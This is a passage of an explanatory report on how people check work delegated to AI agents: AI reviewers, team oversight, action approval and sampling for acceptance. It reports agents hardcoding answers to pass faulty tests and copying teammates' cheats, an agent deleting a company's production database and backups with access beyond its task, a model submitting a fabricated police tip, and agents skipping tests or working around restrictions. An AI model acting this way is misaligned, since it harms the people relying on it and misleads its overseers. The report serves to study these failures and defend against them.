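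The detector paper's worst mistake was to conclude from the failure of six approaches that every other approach would fail too. Even a complete audit of the numbers wouldn't have caught this, because the six approaches really had failed. Nguyen called the conclusion "a huge leap", and he needed only the argument and some knowledge of the field to see it. Other mistakes are visible only in the code and logs. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* had reviewers examine agents' papers together with the files behind them, and concluded that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the lenient AI reviewer in Kirgis's study, can't be trusted by itself.

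### Research that a program can score

Programs can measure the results of some research. In PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark described in Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, an agent gets a small language model and a target test, such as a set of maths problems, and has ten hours on one GPU to train the model to do better on the test. A program then scores the trained model. In early 2026 the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Human teams had reached 51.1% with the same models, so the agent achieved about 36% of their gain.

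Anyone who wants a better model for that test can easily check whether the agent has produced one, without reading a paper or trusting the agent's account of its work, and can discard the model if it isn't better. Automatic scoring also lets an agent try many ideas and keep those that work. Kirgis and colleagues list a project from May 2026 in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline.

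But the score is meaningful only if the agent followed the rules. PostTrainBench forbids agents from training on the test questions, altering the scoring program or substituting a different model, because each could raise the score without any useful research. Someone still has to check for violations. A high score also doesn't show that the model will do well on other tasks, or which of the agent's changes helped. Epoch AI's agents also had scores to improve, but these were misleading because the agents were supposed to find out whether a method worked, not whether one trained model was good.

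OpenAI's best-known example falls somewhere between these cases. It reported that Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, after a researcher gave it a "fairly under-specified prompt". According to The Decoder, the instructions were to find the right training settings, choose GPUs, start the training and check that it was running correctly. This is a substantial engineering task to delegate, but the agent didn't have to invent the training method or choose the research question.

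### Whether better models will solve the problem

The models in both experiments date from mid-2026, so some of their failures may already be out of date. As Kirgis and colleagues note, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its failure may be weak evidence of what Anthropic's best models can do. Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement and plan to repeat their test.

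Newer evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily. The finding also concerns researchers working with AI, so it doesn't show that agents can safely be handed whole projects. Agents could double a team's speed just by doing its engineering.

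The newest results are less encouraging for work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of Epoch AI's employees. But agents proved famous conjectures in the same months, so they don't seem to lack inventiveness in general. In mathematics, a proof checker rejects their failed attempts, and developers can use such automatic checks to train better models. They can't do this as easily when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm.

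An AI reviewer that could reliably recognise good research might fill that gap. The reviewers in Kirgis's study repeatedly rejected two bad papers, which is promising, but they had no good papers to judge, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

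## Agents that check other agents

A person who delegates a task to an agent can have another agent review the work, and then read only the verdict. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found that agents were the only recorded reviewers for 59% of those that got any review. Agent review protects a project more when the reviewing agent catches more defects, and when it catches ones that the other checks miss.

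### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of defects. If their errors are independent, both miss a given defect 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If they always miss the same defects, both miss 40%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For the cases in between, let m be each reviewer's miss rate and ρ the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The share that both miss is

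m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.4 and ρ = 0.39, that is about 25%. The 0.39 was measured on a task other than code review. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors were so correlated that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Nine independent voters would almost never all make the same mistake. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and people often disagreed about the sentences too, so the 0.39 may not apply to code.

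Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to have the same gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so better reviewers may make more similar mistakes.

A reviewer can also pick up an error from what it reads. Suppose the agent that builds the shop's discount-code box decides that customers may combine codes, and says so in its summary. A reviewer that treats the summary as the requirement will confirm that codes combine. The agent's own tests will also pass, because they check for the same decision. For this reason, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tests are no longer independent evidence when AI writes both them and the code. The reviewer needs the original brief, but even that may not be enough. In the employee data task,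 asking the agent whether its work met every requirement didn't expose the leakage.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

The best recent results are encouraging. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave review agents 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. Opus 5 even found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the code.

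Agents did up to 25.5% worse on code from a large company, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project. That code was also absent from the models' training data, whereas some of the open-source fixes may have been included. Yang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes relied on misleading descriptions or code comments.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI review on 90 agent-written changes to the web framework Django, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. According to stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were wrong. At high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes (45%) and rejected only two of the 35 correct ones. At low effort, it accepted 67% of the wrong changes. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, high-effort review raises the share that are correct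 from 83% before review to 91% among accepted changes.

The stricter tests may be too strict. For 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the failing test may check something the problem report doesn't require, so some of the reviewer's apparent misses may not have been mistakes. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a tool for this kind of review.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers outside coding by planting 357 errors in 30 scientific papers (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*). The best systems found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% of those in the machine learning papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints about the original papers were clearly false, but for the system that found 81%, nine of 69 (13%) were.

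Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence for a referee report, and 61% when given detailed instructions on what to check. But it never opened the cited papers, although it could have. A system that had to retrieve them found 47% of the citation errors, compared with Claude Code's 27%. Requiring an important step is therefore safer than making it optional.

An AI reviewer whose comments sound sensible may still miss most defects. In a test reported in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects.

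### Fresh sessions, other models and other kinds of check

The simplest way to make a reviewer more independent is to start a new session, so that it doesn't see the reasoning behind the work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. A review in a fresh session found 27% of them, while a second review in the original session found 23% and raised more false alarms. A single review in the original session found 28%. The fresh session scored slightly higher than the single review on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Starting a fresh session takes little effort, but this study is weak evidence that it helps much by itself.

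The evidence for using a different model as the checker is somewhat better. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that checking by another model family often works better than self-checking. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, shows how hard the comparison is. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs, and an OpenAI model looked for the faulty ones that had passed the visible tests. One reading caught 10.7% of these. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs.

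A stronger Anthropic model's fault detection rate was 26.4 percentage points lower than the OpenAI model's over eight readings, and it flagged only 3.3% of the correct programs. Much of the difference, which could look like leniency towards a related model, was in what each model classed as serious enough to block. When Dong counted minor objections as well as serious ones, the Anthropic model caught more faults than OpenAI's (59.1% compared with 34.5%) and raised more false alarms.

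Combining a model with an ordinary program helped more. In one of Dong's experiments, a program traced every number in a report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports with inconsistent numbers, but none of the 25 in which the report, the results file and the log all contained the same false result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. In another experiment, a program caught 92 of 140 faulty datasets, the auditor caught 65, and together they caught 112. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 114.

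### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Another problem is that each agent in a team may leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. In one, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the required 27 at $4,000 each would average $1,080 across all 100. The other tasks were a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation, and ten consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

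In the programming teams, a manager divided the work among eight coders who couldn't message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs, while with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. So testing a model alone doesn't predict how a team of its copies will behave.

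Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less about a problem because someone else might deal with it. They had an AI model read every transcript and record, with a supporting quotation, whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis patients, and tried to fix it. The model also recorded when agents left the repair to someone else or argued that none was needed. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program less, noticed the problem less often, and were less likely to try to fix it.

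Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap fell to four points. They assigned the team structures at random but could only observe these behaviours, so the analysis doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap between single agents and teams.

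Mutual critique didn't reliably help. The researchers tried having coders review one another, giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, and making the manager approve everything, with and without instructions to look for safety problems. These reviews may have been unreliable because each still began from one coder's part, and eight approved parts can make a dangerous program if nobody runs them together. A group chat helped greatly with Mythos Preview on the sepsis task but not at all with Claude Opus 4.6. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

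Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average sepsis score 26 points above the ordinary team's. Most of the gain was associated with more testing and fixing. A safety specification, which the manager wrote and shared before dividing up the work, added 15 points without more testing, apparently by making each coder more cautious. The lead and the specification together added 32 points. On the news task, the lead alone made almost no difference, but the combination closed about two-thirds of the gap. Carlini's compiler team had no leader either, but its tests of the whole program served part of the same purpose.

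### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that can see one another's work can also copy its faults. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer. The agents had instructions not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task honestly.

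An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules. Suppose the task is to add two numbers and the faulty test requires 2 + 3 to equal 6. An honest agent submits code that adds the numbers correctly and fails the test, or it reports the mistake in the test. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 6 whenever the inputs are 2 and 3.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

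Rejecting the cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. The record also shows them how to cheat, even when the cheat is labeled "rejected". Since every honest solution fails the faulty test, the rejected cheat may be the only example of code that passes. Vaid hasn't tested whether deleting it from the record would stop the copying.

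The timing of a warning mattered. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that was recorded as accepted. Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This is a good reason to start new sessions between tasks.

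All the problems had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary work. Agents may also cheat less if they can report a broken test. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) found that a reporting tool, combined with a rule against cheating, significantly reduced cheating.

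### Which checks to hand over

Agents can take over checks that have a written standard and can be settled with evidence, such as whether every number in a report matches its source or whether code treats the test inputs as special cases. The reviewer that caught nearly all of Vaid's cheats ran the same model as the agents it reviewed, so a model can enforce an explicit rule even on work produced by the same model. If an ordinary program can do the check, an agent should write and run one. In a team, one agent should be responsible for running the assembled work on real data and have the authority to fix any problems it finds.

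A general search for defects is worth delegating as a first pass because it finds many and costs little to run, but it shouldn't be the only basis for accepting changes. At the rates in Shen, Zhang and Wang's study, a reviewer given 100 changes would pass about 86, including about eight that are wrong. A person who reads only the flagged changes will miss those eight, so the sample for human review has to come from the accepted work, including changes that several reviewers all approved.

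The person also has to look for decisions the brief left open. Of 57 faults that none of Dong's first three model families flagged, two AI raters judged that 44 concerned behaviour the instructions didn't settle. Adding reviewers can't reveal whether the shop owner wants customers to combine discount codes, but an agent can list such questions for her to answer.

Someone also has to test the reviewing agent. The shop owner's developer could put a few old bugs back into a copy of the checkout code and count how many the agent reports. That gives a catch rate for her own project, which may be very different from published rates.

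## A deleted company database and the approval of agent actions

A human reviewer or another agent can reject bad code before anyone uses it. But agents also run commands, delete files and fill in forms while they work, and a review of the finished work comes too late to stop those actions. In April 2026 a programming agent deleted a small company's main database and its backups in nine seconds, while the company's founder sat at his computer.

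### Nine seconds at PocketOS

*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, based on a public post by its founder, Jeremy Crane, and an interview with him. On 24 April, Crane was using the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes before customers see them. It hit a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

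The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on. The agent deleted the volume using access that was unrelated to its task and allowed far more than PocketOS had realised. The same command deleted the volume's backups. Rental companies lost reservations and new customer sign-ups. Crane learned something was wrong when he started getting texts about systems going down.

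The disruption lasted 30 hours. Crane and Railway both said afterwards that the data had been restored (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). PocketOS had lost the backups it was counting on, so the recovery depended on Railway's help.

Crane, posting as lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blamed "systemic failures" at Cursor and Railway. He complained that Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. He also wrote that PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in the project's settings, and that the agent later wrote a "confession" listing the ones it had broken.

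The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution about the details because some come from the chatbot. A model can write a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour, so the agent's confession is poor evidence of why it acted. The evidence that the database was deleted and recovered doesn't depend on that confession.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says the agent worked on live infrastructure rather than only in a test environment. This is compatible with Crane's account because, although the task concerned the staging copy, nothing stopped the agent from reaching the live system.

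The loss at PocketOS happened before there was finished work to check, so a review, however careful, would not have reduced it. Watching the agent wouldn't have helped much either, because a person can hardly read, understand and stop a command in nine seconds.

A request for permission might have prevented the deletion, but only if it made clear that the volume held live customer data and that deleting it would also delete its backups. The staging and production volumes had the same name, so someone who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved a request that gave only the name.

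### A false tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks

PocketOS learned almost immediately that its database had been deleted because customers' systems stopped working. Other harmful actions cause no visible trouble. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page described nobody.

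Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions, which forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. An ordinary program could have blocked all form submissions, because detecting one doesn't take the judgment needed to decide whether a false tip is "destructive". This would also have blocked harmless tasks that needed a form.

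Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Nearly all of it arose because nobody had looked for the tip in the logs, where the evidence had been since July.

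The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it didn't mislead an investigation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and others, such as models working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

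### When the result is fine but the conduct isn't

An agent can also complete a task in a way the person would never have allowed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Pochampally and colleagues in which people often regretted delegating when an agent overstepped its authority, even if they rated the final output as successful. A maintainer who checked only the output would have missed the problem in these cases.

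Mittal and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for what they call delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They left out complaints that an agent wasn't capable enough. A language model found 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure. These posts contained 6,623 examples, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories.

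One user wanted advice on a document, but the agent started rewriting it. Another asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. Work outside the requested task made up 7.5% of the examples, and consequential steps taken without asking made up 4.2%. People also object to unnecessary requests for permission, which made up 1.2%, so an agent that asks about everything isn't a complete solution.

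These percentages don't measure how often each failure happens, because people are more likely to post about dramatic or infuriating experiences and most of the posts came from programming communities. The researchers also gave 73 experienced users short scenarios and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. The categories' ranking by frequency on Reddit was almost unrelated to their ranking by these users' experience (ρ = 0.03).

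Participants considered the more severe failures harder to notice. Of the 16 who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, compared with five of the 17 who rated bypassing a security control. The second figure may be too low, because people can only report failures they noticed. Each category had just 14 to 17 ratings, and participants judged how noticeable a failure would be instead of trying to detect one. Still, someone who asks colleagues "has the agent ever done anything bad?" will probably hear too little about the worst cases. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure.

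### What people approve without looking closely

In action approval, an agent pauses before a step, shows the person what it is about to do, and waits for permission. This differs from reviewing code because the person must predict the step's effect, often in the middle of other work. The effect may also never appear in the code. An agent can delete the wrong file or read a password and still produce a good program.

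Approval is a weaker safeguard when people are asked for it often. Suppose an agent asks for permission 50 times a day, and one request in 2,000 is dangerous. The person will see a dangerous request about once every 40 working days. Reading each request for 15 seconds would take over eight hours across those 40 days, almost all of it spent on harmless requests. People in this position learn to click "yes", which researchers call approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve nearly all requests, though that doesn't by itself show carelessness if most requests are harmless.

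*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how carefully they reviewed generated code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Just over half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

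The share who often did this ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so people do distinguish between actions. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. A developer who neither examines a request nor keeps a log may never find out about an action like the police tip.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among developers aware of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. This is still a correlation, and part of it could come from people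 who tend to tick many boxes in a survey.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the action types, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It could also be that careful developers tend to both inspect diffs and review actions closely.

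Wu and colleagues recruited survey respondents mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a site for paid surveys, and didn't try to get a representative sample. About 64% of respondents lived in the United States. The researchers discarded most of the 583 submissions, often because people had finished too quickly, so they may have removed some genuine answers and kept some fake ones. The answers are also self-reported. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, and the survey doesn't show how many of the approvals did any harm. It supports the conclusion that people who review code carefully don't always approve actions carefully, but 61% is an uncertain estimate for developers in general.

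Wu and colleagues also asked what would make people willing to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% mentioned being able to see what the agent was doing and why, and 34% mentioned firm limits on what it could do. Only 19% included ways to contain or undo mistakes. One developer would give an agent broad freedom if it couldn't easily cause "a large, silent failure". More reliable agents would cause such failures less often, but people would then have even less reason to read each approval request.

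### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them, an effect they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the same problem as PocketOS, that agents can do irreversible things. Someone therefore has to judge actions as they happen, but agents produce plans, reasoning and commands faster than people can read them. People who are also trying to do their own work start approving by habit, and they get worse at spotting trouble because they no longer practise the underlying task.

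Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward agents for sounding confident. This mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a possibility, without evidence that it has happened.

In the usage records described earlier, experienced Claude Code users approved more automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. This counts against the strongest version of the argument and fits the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions.

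But developers seem to interrupt agents mainly to steer them. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Dangerous commands may just be rarer than misunderstandings. Even so, someone good at noticing that an agent has chosen the wrong design isn't necessarily good at stopping a deletion, and at PocketOS there was almost no time to interrupt. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and there was no sign that they compensated with more safeguards.

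The evidence that supervising agents makes people generally worse at judging them is weaker than the evidence that approval is unreliable. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people writing essays with chatbots or using older kinds of automation, and the fall in endoscopists' detection rates is also indirect evidence about agents. No one has yet shown directly that developers examine requests less closely as a session goes on. Wu and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for future work, although research on computer security warnings has found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings.

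Mitchell and colleagues argue that people seldom read agents' explanations closely and may trust an agent more because it provided one, so clearer explanations may not solve the problem as some people expect. For example, people who used the display with green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study were more confident in wrong answers.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest many changes to how people supervise agents. A company could plant a request that should be refused and see whether the supervisor approves it. A supervisor who does may need a break or a different task. People could also write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review related changes together instead of approving each one. Planted requests would at least measure how often supervisors catch bad requests, but they are also workplace surveillance. Most of these ideas still need testing with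 agents.

### Limits that work when nobody is paying attention

PocketOS had safety rules, and Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 what not to do. Both limits were instructions, which a model can misread or disregard. Limits enforced outside the model apply regardless of what it decides, though each has weaknesses.

| Limit | Effect on the PocketOS deletion | Effect on the police tip | How it can fail |
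|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Blocks it | Blocks it, if the agent can't submit forms | Someone grants more access than they realise |
| Separate test environment | Confines it to the copy | Sends the tip to an imitation website | The environment has a forgotten connection to the real one |
| Backups the agent can't reach | Makes recovery quicker | None | The backup is old or doesn't work |
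| A person's approval for a short list of actions | Pauses it | Pauses it, if the list covers forms | The list has a gap, or the person approves by habit |

Narrow permissions are the best place to start because they prevent harm without needing anyone's attention. The office manager with the donor list could give the agent copies of her three spreadsheets and no access to the charity's email. If the agent ruined the copies, she could make new ones. On a larger system, someone has to find out what each login allows. PocketOS hadn't done this for the access its agent used.

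An agent that can't complete a task as given may also work around a restriction instead of stopping. Most of Claude's unintended actions in Anthropic's October report were of this kind, which the company calls "persistence". The brief should therefore tell the agent to stop and report when it is blocked, but the person shouldn't rely on that instruction to protect anything important.

A separate environment gives the agent more freedom to experiment, provided it really is separate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One incident happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Before handing over a task, someone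 can check the separation by trying to open an outside web page or read a harmless live file from inside the test environment, both of which should fail.

Backups are useful when prevention fails, but they must be stored where the agent cannot delete them. They restore only the data that existed when they were made, so a car rental company with a nightly backup could still lose a full day of reservations. Someone should practise restoring the data, since an untested backup may not work when needed. Restoring a backup cannot undo an email, a payment or a tip to the police, so these actions need a limit that applies before the agent acts.

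That leaves actions that an agent must sometimes prepare but shouldn't take alone. A sensible short list would cover deleting live data or backups, spending money, changing who has access to a system, and sending anything to people outside the organisation. The last item would have covered the tip form, even though nobody had thought of police websites. The tool or the hosting company has to enforce the list by blocking each action until a person approves it.

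A short list also makes each request easier to take seriously. If only one in a hundred of the agent's requests needs a person, the developer who was answering 50 a day will answer one every two days. If the list includes the dangerous request, the developer will see it among 20 requests over the 40 working days instead of among 2,000. Each request can then show which system the action affects, what will change and whether anyone can undo it. Wu and colleagues expect such previews to improve decisions, but nobody has yet tested this with coding agents.

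Teams should agree on the list. In Wu's survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. If each developer sets their own limits, how well a company's database is protected may depend more on who is using the agent than on what the agent could destroy.

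## How much to check, and how often: a worked calculation

Limits on an agent's actions can prevent some damage, but they don't ensure that its work is right. Someone still has to decide how much of the finished work to check and, on a long task, how often to check progress. The calculations in this section cover two invented jobs, with invented error rates and review times. In the first, a hospital's purchasing manager has an agent find the renewal dates in 3,000 supplier contracts. In the second, a developer has an agent spend 40 hours moving a company's booking system to a new database.

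### Acceptance criteria for 3,000 contracts

The manager wants a spreadsheet of dates so that the hospital can cancel contracts it no longer needs. Checking one date against its contract takes her three minutes, so checking all of them would take 150 hours.

Before the hand-off, she writes a brief that requires the agent to give each contract's renewal date, the page, and the exact words it relied on. If the contract doesn't settle the date, the agent must write "unclear". She defines the renewal date as the first day of the next term if nobody cancels, and says that a signed amendment overrides the original contract.

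She also writes acceptance criteria, which are the conditions the spreadsheet must meet before she will use it. She is less likely to lower her standard for a neat-looking result if she writes them first. Wang and colleagues report that developers rarely take the equivalent step of writing tests before they prompt an AI tool. The manager then decides how to check each requirement.

| Requirement | Check | Accept if |
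|---|---|---|
| Every contract appears exactly once | Automatic | No exceptions |
| The quoted words appear on the page given | Automatic | No exceptions |
| The date follows from the quoted words | Human sample | No errors in the sample |
| Amended contracts have the amended date | Separate human sample | No errors in the sample |
| Dates are right for contracts worth over $1 million or marked "unclear" | Full human review | Every date is right |
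| The definition of "renewal date" suits the hospital's purpose | Full human review | The legal department agrees before the agent starts |

Automatic checks come first because they cover every contract and take almost none of her time. They can also catch more errors than an AI reviewer. *PaperAnchor* (2026) randomly sampled 300 numbers that AI writers had added to or changed in draft papers, and found that about 4% were wrong. A program that recalculated the numbers from the raw data caught 11 of the 13 errors that a human checker confirmed, while an AI auditor caught two. The program also flagged 24 correct numbers. Thirteen errors are too few for a precise catch rate, but the gap is large. For the contracts, though, a program can confirm only that the quoted words exist, so someone has to read them to check that they support the date.

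### How many contracts to sample

If a share p of the dates is wrong, a randomly chosen contract has a 1 − p chance of being right. The chance that n such contracts are all right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 2% of the dates are wrong, which is 60 contracts. If the manager checks a sample of 149, which takes about seven and a half hours, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The formula for this sample size assumes the same contract can be drawn twice, so 145 are enough if she avoids repeats.

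She can use the sample to decide whether to accept the spreadsheet, but not to correct it. If 60 dates were wrong, she would find about three and leave 57. She therefore has to work out what caused the errors, have the agent correct the dates for every contract with the same feature, and draw a new sample.

The formula also holds only if she recognises every error she looks at. If she notices only 40%, close to the share of silent defects that programmers repaired in the gym experiment, her chance of noticing an error in any one contract falls from 2% to 0.8%. She then needs to check 373 contracts, which takes almost 19 hours. Reviewers of other kinds of document may also miss most errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.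 Some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been false alarms, and the vendor had an interest in the result.

Checking a larger sample makes up for occasional lapses of attention, but not for a kind of error the manager never recognises. She may do better to improve each check, for example by writing down the date from the contract before looking at the agent's answer.

### What a clean sample shows

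If the manager finds no errors in 149 contracts, some of the other dates could still be wrong. To put a limit on how many, she can calculate the error rate p at which a random sample of n contracts would contain no errors only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if n random items contain no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n.

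For 149 contracts, the limit is about 2%, so up to 60 dates could be wrong. A clean sample of 300 would lower the limit to 1%, or 30 dates. If she notices only 40% of errors, the limit for 149 contracts rises to 3/(0.4 × 149), or about 5%, which is 150 dates.

It is easy to read too much into a small sample with no errors. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), human experts reviewed 24 randomly chosen decisions that an AI model had made about clinical trial data, and agreed with all of them. With only 24 items, that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

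A clean sample says even less about whether the spreadsheet is free of errors. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how far such a pass should raise a reviewer's confidence. Let q be the chance that a faulty spreadsheet passes. If the manager starts out thinking that the spreadsheet is equally likely to be perfect or to contain a certain number of errors, the chance that it is perfect after passing is

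1 / (1 + q)

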